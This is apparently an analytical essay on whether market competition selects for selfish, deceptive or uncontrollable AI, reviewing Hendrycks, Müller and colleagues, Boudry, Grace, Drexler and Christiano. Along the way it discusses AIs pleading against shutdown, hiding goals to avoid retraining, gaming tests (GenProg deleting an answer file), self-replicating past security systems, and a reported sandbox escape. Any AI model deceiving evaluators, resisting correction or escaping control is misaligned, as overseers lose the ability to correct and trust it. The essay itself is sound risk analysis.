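Hendrycks expects selfishness, in the biologist's sense, to spread. Behaviour is selfish if it helps an individual propagate its own information, such as its genes or code, often at the expense of others. Helping close relatives counts too, since they carry much of the same information. Selfish behaviour doesn't require selfish intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal can eat the ant and become the fluke's next host. The fluke doesn't know this spreads its genes, but flukes that had this effect on ants left more descendants.

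Hendrycks applies the word "selfish" to AI broadly. He counts an AI that pleads with people not to turn it off, since some of them will keep it running. He also counts an AI that puts someone out of work by taking over their job, even if it doesn't know what a human is. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, defines selfish traits more simply as those that expand the influence of AIs at the expense of humans.

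On either definition, an honest refund agent can count as selfish if it works so well that every retailer dismisses its refund staff. The agent's goals and conduct may be exactly what the retailers wanted, but the people who lost their jobs are still harmed. So even if competition favours selfish AI in this sense, it may not favour AI that lies or resists control, and Hendrycks needs a further step to show that it does.

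### From autonomous to deceptive

Hendrycks first argues for the prevalence claim, that firms will copy whichever AI achieves its goals with little human help. He then goes further by pointing out that firms will see an AI's results but not how it got them, so they will copy the most effective AIs, including any that use harmful or illegal methods without getting caught. He compares this to Volkswagen's cars, which passed official tests because their software cut emissions only during the test. Punishment may not remove such behaviour. Hendrycks cites the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who observed that predatory people usually restrain themselves when they might be punished, so their predatory tendencies survive.

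This step requires that harmful methods give an advantage, that some agents use them, and that whoever copies those agents doesn't notice the harm or doesn't mind it. Hendrycks gives some reasons to expect this. An AI that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, if buyers can't tell them apart. A company is also less likely to switch off an AI that it has built into its daily operations, even if keeping it is unwise.

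The step can happen while people still control copying. Hendrycks sees little use in distinguishing artificial selection by people from natural selection, because people under competitive pressure choose what keeps them competitive. He would describe a manager who copies the most profitable refund agent as carrying out natural selection. One could equally call it domestication for profit, in which case the agent will be honest only if honesty is profitable or the manager checks for it. In a passage in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich doubt that even a ruthless market would favour selfish AI while people plan the selection. Later in Hendrycks's story, AIs design their successors and people lose control of copying as well.

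The step doesn't assume a particular training method either, but it does assume that buyers can't see how an AI works. Hendrycks points out that seeing how an AI works has become harder. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. The stronger systems that replaced such programs learned for themselves, and even their developers understand them poorly. But Volkswagen's software fooled regulators without machine learning, since they were testing the exhaust and not the code.

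Training still affects how many dishonest agents there are to choose from. If every developer used a method that reliably produced honest agents, there would be no dishonest ones for competition to select. But Hendrycks expects that some developers would use a more profitable method.

Hendrycks's argument supports a claim about conduct better than one about goals, because a retailer that copies whichever agent saves the most money is selecting for what agents do, whatever their goals. He has a separate argument about goals, which he calls fitness convergence. He argues that if AIs can edit their own values, those that come to value their own spread above everything else will outcompete the rest. This also requires that people can't or won't stop them from spreading. In slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks (2024) calls some amount of misalignment inevitable given natural selection.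 That is plausible for conduct, since some cheating usually goes unnoticed, but he has given less reason to believe it about goals.

### Kinship, reciprocity and morality

Evolution also produced vampire bats that feed hungry neighbours and bees that die defending the hive. Hendrycks considers whether the mechanisms behind this behaviour would protect humans from AI, and thinks most would fail or backfire.

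Kinship favours helping a relative when

*r × b > c,*

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Two identical copies of an AI have an *r* of 1, so selection can favour any sacrifice by one that gains the other more than it costs. Between an AI and a human, *r* is close to zero. Kinship would therefore make AIs loyal to one another. Competition between groups has a similar effect, in Hendrycks's view. It can make members of a group kind to one another and vicious to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, and a group made up only of AIs would outcompete a mixed group unless the humans contributed something.

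Reciprocity works between strangers as long as the favour is likely enough to be returned. If helping someone costs an agent $1 and earns a favour worth $5 at their next meeting, helping pays when the chance of another meeting is above 20%. If the returned favour is worth only 50 cents, helping never pays. Hendrycks expects humans to have too little to offer in return once AIs far surpass them, and he compares this to how rarely people cooperate with ravens. A reputation for helpfulness would lose its value for the same reason.

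This assumes that people have only their work to offer. As long as they own the computers, pay for the electricity and decide which agents to copy, they can offer an AI its continued existence, and it may cooperate a lot in return. So reciprocity fails only if people have already lost control of copying, or use that control so predictably that an AI gains nothing by treating them well.

Hendrycks also doubts that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. For greater intelligence to protect people in this way, reason would need to be able to discover moral truths, those truths would need to be good for humans, and AIs would need to act on them. For example, an AI that sincerely wanted to maximise pleasure might decide that humans take up too much space and energy.

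### Hendrycks's remedies

Some of Hendrycks's remedies change the AI itself. Developers could give it the objective of following a "moral parliament", in which simulated delegates for different moral theories bargain and vote on what it should do. They could also add an artificial conscience, a separate module that blocks immoral actions, and use other software to inspect the AI's internal workings for signs of deception. Hendrycks also suggests that AIs, with human help, could form an alliance against any AI that seeks too much power. He calls this a Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes, and admits that it would fail if one AI were stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people.

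His other remedies address the competition itself. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, and companies and nations to cooperate to "extinguish competitive pressures". He also advises against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would limit people's ability to influence which AIs spread.

If Hendrycks is right about competition, changing the AI won't be enough to solve the problem. A developer that adds a conscience to its refund agent accepts a limit that its rivals don't have. The conscience will spread only if buyers will pay for it or the law requires it of everyone, so the solution has to come mostly from regulation and international cooperation.

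### Breeders and ecosystems

In Hendrycks's account, firms do most of the copying, at least to begin with. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also consider AI that people no longer breed. They define evolvable AI as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. This would require copying, variation and selection, as in biology, but it could go faster. An AI can pass on what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the blacksmith's muscles. It could also borrow useful code from other systems and plan its changes instead of waiting for lucky mutations.

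Müller and colleagues distinguish two scenarios. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as when a retailer chooses among refund agents. Developers already breed AI in this sense. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that they have evolved better instructions for language models, and that a project called AutoML-Zero evolved short programs that rediscovered core ideas of machine learning from basic mathematical operations. In the "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever spreads, persists, takes resources or evades limits becomes common. An agent that used stolen refunds to rent servers for more copies of itself would belong to this second scenario.

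Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario the less dangerous one, but they don't think it is safe. AI developers breed for cognitive ability, which may also make an AI better at deceiving them, whereas breeding cows for milk did not make the cows better at escaping. People still control the copying in this scenario, but the argument assumes that the ability they breed for weakens that control.

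A breeder can also miss a danger that selection does not favour. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a refund agent passes a thousand random tests without an error, its error rate could still, statistically, be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 errors in a million complaints. If even one of those errors could empty the company's bank account, passing the tests is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

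### Evolution inside computers

Decades of experiments with digital evolution suggest what might happen without a breeder. In Tierra, which Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Nobody programmed a goal for them. Parasites evolved that skipped the resource-intensive steps of copying by exploiting neighbouring programs. Their hosts evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, and then cheats spread among them.

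Avida, another platform, keeps its programs in separate protected memory and rewards them for logic tasks. Its parasites usually take 80% of a host's energy, and they make the hosts more diverse and complex. But the International Society for Artificial Life notes that a researcher, Luis Zaman, introduced the parasites, so Tierra is better evidence that they can arise unaided. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala (2026) studied programs that began to copy themselves spontaneously. The tasks in their environment changed how they copied themselves, and the copying changed how they evolved to solve the tasks.

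GenProg, a program that repairs faulty software by evolving it, shows how selection can go wrong even when people control all the copying and the programs have no goals of their own. *The artificial life lesson* describes a case in which the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that returned an empty list, which passed. In another case, the tests compared a program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file, after which every program got a perfect score. These cases resemble the step in Hendrycks's argument from good results to bad methods, although the cheats were much easier to notice than a clever deception would be.

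### Who controls the copying

The parasites in Tierra harmed other programs, not people. Müller and colleagues argue that AI could harm people too, because the two share resources. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their view that an AI that copies itself efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that humans need to survive. The AI doesn't have to hate anyone or be especially clever to do this, just as the rabies virus manipulates the behaviour of mammals without any intelligence.

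This step assumes that people have lost control of copying. It doesn't depend on how the AI learned its abilities, as long as its copies can vary and pass on their differences. But it requires a different kind of autonomy from the one that speed and cost favour. A refund agent might settle a million complaints without supervision and still have no way to start or pay for another copy of itself. So even if competition makes autonomous refund agents common, they won't form an ecosystem unless firms let them reproduce or they manage to do so without permission.

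Müller and colleagues think an AI could use deception to gain leverage over people, then use that leverage to gain the ability to reproduce. In their reply, they cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. An ecosystem would also need AIs that keep themselves running generation after generation, and The Brighter Side of News reports that in the original paper Müller and colleagues still treat maintenance as something humans provide.

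They mainly recommend that people keep complete central control over AI reproduction. They argue that anything less selects for AI that can escape control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a security system deletes 99.9% of unauthorised copies, but a rare variant gets past it half the time. The variant is then 500 times as likely to survive as an ordinary copy. If the system improves to delete 99.99% of ordinary copies but still misses the variant half the time, the variant becomes 5,000 times as likely to survive.

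Imperfect control can still work if it stops the AI from multiplying before a variant that evades it appears. If each copy tries to make a hundred more and the system deletes 99.9% of them, each leaves a tenth of a copy on average, and the line soon dies out. A variant that loses only half its copies would leave fifty. The danger therefore depends on how quickly evasive variants arise, and an AI that can plan its own changes might produce one much sooner than bacteria would.

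Müller and colleagues also recommend routine tests for deception, records of where an AI's components came from, and human approval before an AI can be deployed or run its own copies. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) adds that regulators need a measurable threshold for when a system has become evolvable enough to warrant these controls.

Before the PNAS paper, *Robot Evolution* proposed that evolving robots should reproduce only in a few central facilities, each of which could have a "kill switch". Central control is easier for robots than for AI models because robots need a factory. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with a suitable computer can copy the model, so central control would have to cover everyone who has already downloaded it.

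## The case that competition selects obedient and limited AI

Müller and colleagues want people to keep control over which AIs get copied. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that people already have this control, and that while they keep it, even fierce competition need not favour AI that deceives or resists them. Their objection applies only to the claim that competition makes AI misaligned. An obedient refund agent can still work all night unsupervised, so a reader can accept both the objection and everything Gwern says about the spread of autonomy.

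Other critics argue that buyers may want autonomous AI only for narrow jobs. A retailer, for example, wants an agent that settles complaints within company policy, not one that would take over a delivery firm to reduce breakages. If most buyers are like this, competition could make AI that acts without approval very common, while AI that pursues a goal by any available route stays rare. This wouldn't require the AI to be especially obedient, because it would never search for options far outside its job.

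### More and less Darwinian

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, but they think the conditions are too easy to meet to support a prediction that AI will be selfish. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats natural selection as a matter of degree. He compares populations by features such as how accurately offspring copy their parents, whether a small change in design makes only a small difference to success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Wild animals and plants are clear cases of natural selection. Empires are a marginal case because strong ones grow but don't reproduce in any clear sense, and most computer viruses are marginal because they reproduce but don't vary.

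A wild animal inherits its traits from one or two parents, whereas AI developers borrow from everyone, including their competitors. Suppose one retailer's agent reads photographs of broken goods unusually well but also misleads customers. Rivals would copy the dishonesty too if they had to copy the whole agent, but not if they could add only the photo-reading skill to their own agents. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens as this kind of borrowing increases. However, rivals could also borrow a way of discouraging complaints in order to cut their costs.

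AI also changes in larger steps than living things do, because engineers can replace a whole design at once. Evolution mostly accumulates small changes. In animals and plants, at most about one copying error per ten billion letters of DNA remains after repair in each generation. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear whether variation among AIs would come from copying errors or from designers trying things out.

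Boudry and Friederich give weight to engineers' foresight. Engineers understand AI imperfectly, but they can often predict what a change will do, much as aircraft designers can with the help of aerodynamics. Engineers also choose which versions to keep, and Boudry and Friederich think this matters even more. Even if every new version differed from the last at random, the direction of change would still depend on what the people choosing among them wanted.

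### Domestication

Hendrycks can reasonably count breeding by humans as natural selection in the biological sense. Darwin used animal breeding to introduce the idea in *On the Origin of Species*. But Boudry and Friederich point out that selfishness is typical of blind selection, where nobody chooses what gets selected, and that Hendrycks extends this conclusion to selection in general. Their counterexample is dog breeding, which meets all of Lewontin's conditions. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or stop them from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient, which is close to the opposite of selfish.

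An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats meet this test only partly, because most choose their own mates. AI meets it easily, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild and copying itself with slight variations. Boudry and Friederich also expect developers to try to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or of seeking dominance, which would put such systems at a disadvantage.

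A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People bred some dogs to fight, and an army that copies only its most lethal drones controls their reproduction as fully as a dog breeder does. The result depends on what the breeder wants, as Boudry and Friederich say. A retailer that wants to pay few refunds will select agents that pay few refunds. Domestication is therefore a good answer to the fear that AI will disobey its owner, but it does little to protect people the owner may harm.

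An AI that understood how people were selecting it might hide its selfishness until the selection was over. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the argument assumes what selection was supposed to explain. For selection to produce selfishness gradually, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, and designers would have to fail to correct this every time. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

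Boudry and Friederich seem right about where selfishness could come from, but an AI can get an unwanted goal without selection among AIs. The refund agent that aims at closed complaints for their own sake got that goal in training. If it understood that its developer would retrain it, it would have a reason to hide the goal, and hiding it would keep the developer from selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because they aren't Darwinian, but admit that this distinction would be little consolation after a catastrophe.

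### Aviation and nuclear power

Even a breeder with good intentions might have to select for bad traits to stay in business. Boudry and Friederich test this worry by looking at two other dangerous technologies that developed under competition.

Airlines compete hard for passengers, and flying has become much safer. Airlines investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy per unit generated, even counting accidents and waste, although some early critics predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety. Some analysts now think its safety rules are excessive.

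Neither aviation nor nuclear power isolates the effect of competition. Boudry and Friederich say that competition is compatible with safety when customers prefer safe products, regulators are strict and the law makes companies pay for harm. Aviation meets all three conditions, and plane crashes are also impossible to hide and kill the airline's own customers. Nuclear operators often face much less competition than retailers, since many are state-owned or regulated utilities.

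Boudry and Friederich mention in passing that cars, too, have become safer under competition, but the same market produced Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions tests. Buyers care whether they will survive a crash, and they can look up a model's crash-test results. Exhaust fumes mostly harm other people, and buyers can't measure them in the showroom. Competition improved what buyers cared about and could check, but it didn't stop at least one large firm from cheating on emissions. A refund agent that talks customers out of valid claims looks more like the emissions case than the crash-safety one, because many of those customers will never find out that the retailer owed them money.

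Boudry and Friederich discuss two reasons AI may be harder to regulate than planes or reactors. The first is its range of uses. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant, but nobody can list in advance every way a general AI might go wrong. They answer that a wide range of uses will also bring a wide range of tests and rules, none of which favours instinctive selfishness.

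The other difference is that engineers don't understand the inside of a neural network the way they understand a reactor. Boudry and Friederich reply that for most of history, breeders had no idea how inheritance works. This sometimes had bad results, such as new varieties of potato that turned out to be poisonous. But these were accidents, which breeders could stop growing once they discovered them, and ignorance of inheritance didn't make crops in general steadily more poisonous.

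The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the commercial argument more directly in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be good business, so companies will have their own reasons to keep it under control, and a growing share of human work will be supervising AI. They also want regulation to strengthen those reasons. Their argument is strongest for errors that cost the company money, such as a refund agent paying fraudsters, but a company may profit for years from an agent that wrongly refuses refunds to honest customers.

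### If AI reproduces on its own

Like Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich expect that if people lost control of how AI is copied, many generations of competition would produce AIs that seek dominance and resist attempts to switch them off. Domestic animals that escape and breed on their own go feral, and AI might do the same by copying itself without supervision and competing for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich can't rule out that someone will set up such a contest deliberately, or that AI will escape through human error.

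Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent AIs might plan their own successors, in which case evolution still wouldn't be blind. But dogs became gentle because people wanted gentle dogs, and AIs that choose their own successors may have no such preference. They claim only that natural selection would not be the main worry in that case.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry thinks AI will plausibly go feral at some point, but doubts that this would be the end of the world. He compares feral AI to computer viruses, some of which change their own code to avoid detection. Attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades without a true catastrophe, and in nature parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Humans drove several large animals to extinction, but those animals had nothing like human intelligence to defend them, whereas people would have obedient AIs to hunt down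 the feral ones. This argument works only if the obedient AIs are about as capable as the feral ones and stay obedient while they hunt. Boudry also supports a ban on self-replicating agents.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller and colleagues criticised the comparison with domestic animals as too reassuring in their original paper on evolvable AI. Boudry answered in *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary in the same journal, and Müller and colleagues published their reply in July 2026. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and how well breeding can work until then.

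Müller and colleagues claim that breeding AI for cognitive ability weakens human control. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for strength for decades, and that the programs now far surpass grandmasters but have not become harder to control. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that any gain in ability weakens control. But a chess program can only choose chess moves, so playing better gives it no new way to affect its owner. A refund agent that gets better at understanding people also gets better at persuading them, and this is the kind of ability that worries Müller and colleagues.

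They also objected that no one person or group controls the breeding. Even if the developer of a published model selected for docility, later users may select for addictive conversation or for evading filters. Boudry answers that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and he thinks such variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type. That depends on how much the tastes differ. Hobbyists may want many different things, but ten thousand retailers who all want lower costs could easily select for the same type. Boudry compares the products of users with bad intentions to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be addictive. He grants that the harm is real but attributes it to human intentions rather than blind evolution.

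The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a modified version, and tests how well the new version works. The agents can become better at improving agents as well as at other coding tasks. Müller and colleagues think this brings AI closer to evolving without a breeder. Boudry points out that an agent's chance of leaving offspring depends mainly on two sets of coding problems that humans chose. He is right that this is breeding. But humans also chose the tests that GenProg's useless repairs passed, so a program can pass the tests its breeders chose without doing what they wanted.

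In their July reply, Müller and colleagues emphasize the limits of testing behaviour more. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people will probably have no other way to judge complex AI, and that this carries some risk. Boudry answers that dog breeders also had only appearance and behaviour to go by, and selected dogs that way for thousands of years without understanding the underlying genetics.

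A breeder who sees only behaviour, and sees it badly, can still get rid of a common fault, but may fail to remove one that is skilfully hidden. Suppose again that 10% of refund agents mislead customers, and that each would leave 1.2 successors for every one an honest agent leaves. Now let retailers test all agents before copying them and discard those caught misleading customers. If the tests catch half of the misleading agents, each leaves 0.6 successors on average, and their share falls below 1% within five rounds. Catching more than one in six is enough to make their share decline. Dog breeders rarely had to deal with hidden faults of this kind, because dogs don't know what the breeder is looking for. But if some agents are such skilful liars that the tests catch them only one time in ten, they leave 1.08 successors each on average, and their number relative to honest agents doubles about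 every nine rounds.

Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions, but its genes spread if the trick works. A language model's future spread, he argues, does not depend on whether it fools people. It produces deceptive text because it learned from human writing, and developers respond by training the deception out of the next version. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that competition among AI companies has become a race toward better alignment.

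The claim about stakes seems too strong. If retailers copy whichever refund agent saves the most money, an agent that saves money by fooling customers does depend on deception to spread. Like the moth, the agent doesn't need to know this. Boudry's point about retraining is better, but it applies only to deception that developers notice and want to remove. Researchers have to measure how often models still cheat.

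A reader of Boudry's essay objected that agents running on OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If the reader's account is right, the agents escaped their limits without generations of wild selection. That doesn't contradict Boudry's view of what breeding favours, but it makes it harder to assume that people will keep control of the breeding.

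Finally, the two sides disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want immediate regulation, because the worst outcome experts take seriously is the collapse of human society. Boudry thinks the principle tends to ignore the harm of doing without a technology. He argues that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need special treatment, so in practice the two sides differ mostly about how likely those risks are.

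### Weak pseudo-agents

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, asks how much buyers want AI to pursue goals in the first place. A utility maximiser is at one extreme. It scores every possible outcome and always does whatever it expects to score highest. For many goals, such a system would have a reason to seize any resource that might help. Grace illustrates the range with thermostats. An ordinary one adjusts the heating, and a cleverer one also controls the windows. One close to a maximiser would keep the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

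No real system can be a perfect maximiser, because the calculations are too large. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes toward a goal without being a perfect maximiser, including humans. "Weak pseudo-agents" make some result much more likely but are even less like maximisers than people are. Grace's example is a robot that runs on a huge number of IF-THEN rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house, but it wouldn't search for new ways to do so, and it might be useless in a house with a different layout. It also wouldn't try to make itself more single-minded, since none of its rules leads it to think about improving itself.

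Buyers have some reason to prefer more than this. A system that works out its own strategy saves them the trouble of doing so. But if strong pursuit of a slightly wrong goal leads to disaster, as many people who worry about AI believe, then somewhat strong pursuit of it should lead to smaller troubles, and buyers will notice those. Grace therefore expects buyers to stop well short of maximisers. Suppose a retailer compares three refund agents by their yearly results:

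| Agent | Savings | Retailer's losses from side effects | Other people's losses | Net gain to retailer | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows fixed rules | $100,000 | $0 | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Plans within company policy | $150,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $140,000 | $90,000 |
| Uses any route it finds | $180,000 | $60,000 | $200,000 | $120,000 | −$80,000 |

The retailer buys the agent that plans within policy. The retailer rejects the most ambitious agent, which saves the most but causes it too much trouble. The retailer also rejects the agent with fixed rules, even though that agent would be best overall. Grace similarly argues that buyers will probably choose more agency than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on others, but that there is no reason to expect them to choose a very high degree of it. Grace adds that employers often prefer staff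 who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

A weak pseudo-agent might still turn itself into a maximiser, since inconsistent preferences are wasteful and a clever system could try to remove them. Grace grants that there is some pressure to do this but doubts that it reliably produces a maximiser. For example, a system might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples, so that its preferences run in a circle. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, the circle remains and the system is as inconsistent as before.

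Grace sketched two ways the world might look if these arguments were right. In the first, people mostly want systems like the chatbots and image generators of 2022, which transform an input but don't pursue goals. Products like Amazon's refund agent have made that version look dated. In the second, some AIs trade shares, some direct traffic and some try to make Walmart profitable. They plan and forecast, but they rarely do anything shocking. That version is still plausible, and the AIs in it have a great deal of autonomy.

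### Hard objectives

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that the danger depends on how hard the objective is. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably achieves some objective, whatever goes on inside it, so Grace's tidying robot would count. They agree that such systems can be safe for an easy objective, like driving a car across town. But a system that reliably does something all of humanity currently can't do has to find new approaches, almost by definition. They expect most of those approaches to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They apply the same reasoning to the combined system of an AI that only proposes plans and the people who carry them out.

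Competition can make an easy objective hard. Grace had imagined an AI that helps the Democrats win an election. Jenner and Treutlein grant that it might at first succeed just by placing advertisements very well, without any danger. But once the other party has an equally good system, the AI has to beat that system, which is harder. The same could happen at refund desks. A long list of rules may be enough to catch false claims from human fraudsters, but catching fraudsters who use AI to study the rules would take something more inventive.

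Jenner and Treutlein also doubt that buyers will stop in time. They agree that people probably won't knowingly build AI that will lead to disaster. But things could get worse too gradually for anyone to notice, or methods for controlling AI could work up to some level of ability and then suddenly fail. The retailer in the table can avoid the most ambitious agent only because the losses from using it show up in the accounts within a year.

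Their step from new routes to dangerous routes is weaker. A new mathematical proof, for example, is a new route to a hard objective, and it involves no manipulation. The step is more convincing when success depends on how other people behave, as in elections, markets and wars. Unfortunately, competition is also most likely to keep making the objective harder in those settings. So Grace's argument seems strong for most jobs businesses now give to AI, but weaker where rivals are trying to defeat each other.

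### What machine learning selects

Grace's argument is about what buyers will pay for. In *The Resource Frame*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from what developers select. An animal that fails to survive and reproduce passes nothing on, so every ability that animals have evolved developed because it served survival. AI developers instead select parameters that reduce errors on training tasks, network designs that learn efficiently, training procedures that reliably give useful results, and data that leads to the behaviour they want. They don't reward a system for continuing to exist at any of these levels. Unlike a failed animal, a failed version still contributes to later ones, because the training software uses its errors to work out which way to adjust the parameters.

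Drexler concludes that AI has "responsive agency" by default, meaning it applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. A drive to survive could still appear, but it would need a particular cause. A model might pick it up from reinforcement learning, or by imitating the people in its training text, who mostly want to stay alive and often want power. Drexler also lists profit maximisation by companies or AIs as a possible cause. He regards these risks as easier to deal with than a drive built into intelligence itself, because developers can change their training methods and designs. But competition gives firms reasons to use reinforcement learning and maximise profit, so if these do cause a drive to survive, competition may help produce it.

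Many AI products also lack a single self that could have such a drive. Drexler describes compound systems, in which dozens of specialised models may start up for a short task and then stop. To handle a refund, one model might read the complaint, a second examine the photograph and a third write to the customer, with no lasting entity behind them. Learning from experience doesn't require a lasting entity either. A thousand copies of an agent can pool what they have learned in one shared update, which preserves the knowledge without preserving any individual copy.

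### Planning, choice and action

Drexler would organise highly capable AI much as large organisations already work. Some models would propose plans and others would criticise them. People would choose a plan or ask for changes, and other models would carry out specific tasks with limited authority and resources. Still others would monitor the results and report back. At a retailer, for example, models could propose three refund policies and estimate what each would cost. A manager could pick one, and an agent could pay refunds under it up to a fixed limit. The agent would have a lot of autonomy in handling each complaint but no control over the policy.

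This resembles Carlsmith's chief executive made of separate systems, though Drexler is more hopeful. Drexler thinks each part can be as intelligent as anyone likes, because the limits apply to what it may do and spend. Planning also needn't slow everything down, since a manager who approves a refund policy once a month doesn't delay individual refunds. This is a good answer to Gwern for refunds, where policies can last for months, but a weaker one for a battle or a trading floor, where the plan may be out of date within minutes.

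Drexler thinks the burden of proof favours this approach. Someone who claims that all sufficiently capable AI will become dangerously autonomous has to rule out every design, whereas Drexler needs only one design that stays under control. This counters the claim that intelligence makes such autonomy inevitable, but not the argument from competition, which allows that safe designs exist and predicts that firms will choose faster or cheaper ones. To answer that argument, Drexler would have to show that divided systems can also win customers. Compound systems are already common, which is encouraging, but firms can adopt the specialised models without the human decision between them.

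### Whether AIs have drives

A dispute in 2026 was about the same question of whether an AI is one thing with aims of its own. The AI Futures Project, which had published the pessimistic scenario *AI 2027*, released a more hopeful one called *Plan A*. Séb Krier of Google objected that the new scenario still assumed AI capabilities would come as a "unitary entity with drives of its own". In Boudry's account, the AI Futures Project answered that people in the leading laboratories routinely talk about AIs' motivations because doing so is useful and predictive, and that its scenario contains many AIs with different goals.

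Boudry thinks the second answer misses the point. He takes Krier's "unitary" to mean that each AI would have goals coherent enough to make it a single agent, not that there would be only one AI. A world could contain a million AIs and still have none that is unitary in this sense.

The first answer is better, since talk of goals is justified if it predicts the relevant behaviour. Saying that a refund agent "wants" to close complaints may predict very well how it handles complaints. But whether it has a drive in Krier's sense depends on whether the same aim shows up elsewhere, for instance when the retailer moves it to the purchasing department or tells it that a new version will replace it next week. A single dramatic transcript doesn't settle the matter either, because, as Krier has pointed out, a model will write like a rogue AI if someone puts it in a story about one.

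Competition could also come to favor different traits over time. A reader of Boudry's essay noted that the tasks AI agents can handle have been doubling in length about every seven months, and expected that agents would soon have goals that stay fairly coherent over long periods. Drexler agrees that longer tasks will reward lasting memory and skills, but sees no use in a lasting self that tries to preserve itself. Buyers who want an agent to run a year-long project will want it to keep the same aim throughout, but won't need it to care about its own fate afterwards. It isn't clear, though, that developers know how to build an agent that keeps its aim without caring about its fate.

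### Pleasing people

Drexler doesn't think selection for usefulness makes AI safe. Developers and buyers select AI for its perceived value, which includes how much people like it, and Drexler warns that evolution toward pleasing people could be catastrophic. The main example is social media algorithms. Companies optimised these to hold users' attention, and the algorithms produced addiction, polarisation and a weaker shared sense of what is true. They had no hidden aims and did what their makers selected them to do. Drexler thinks this kind of harm may be more insidious than a rogue AI, because it comes from AI doing well on a measure that people chose.

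Boudry, too, notes that the pressure to make AI helpful and cooperative has made it sycophantic, and treats this as evidence of how thoroughly people have domesticated it. A refund agent, for example, might be selected on the ratings customers give at the end of a conversation. It could learn to be quick, warm and apologetic, and to leave customers happy with a $5 voucher when the retailer owed them $40. The retailer saves money and the customer gives five stars, so neither has a reason to look for a different agent.

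## The case that competition harms people even when each AI does as it is told

The refund agent that sends customers away happy with a $5 voucher scores well on the only thing the retailer measures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects failures like this to spread through much of society. *What failure looks like* (2019) separates goals that people can measure quickly from goals they can't. An AI can learn by trial and error which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would bring about the kind of society Bob wants, because no result would quickly show that its answer was wrong.

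People already find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. Christiano thinks machine learning will widen this gap because it can search through so many more strategies. If a police force wants fewer reported crimes and its officers come up with five ideas, most will probably be ways to prevent crime. If an AI tried five million, the one that lowered reports the most might well be a way to discourage victims from reporting. Drexler describes a similar problem in his warning about AI selected to please people.

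Christiano expects people to notice such tricks for a while, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But as the systems grow more complex, he thinks people will have to find the repairs by trial and error too, which requires another measure. States that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. Because people really will be getting richer for a time, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

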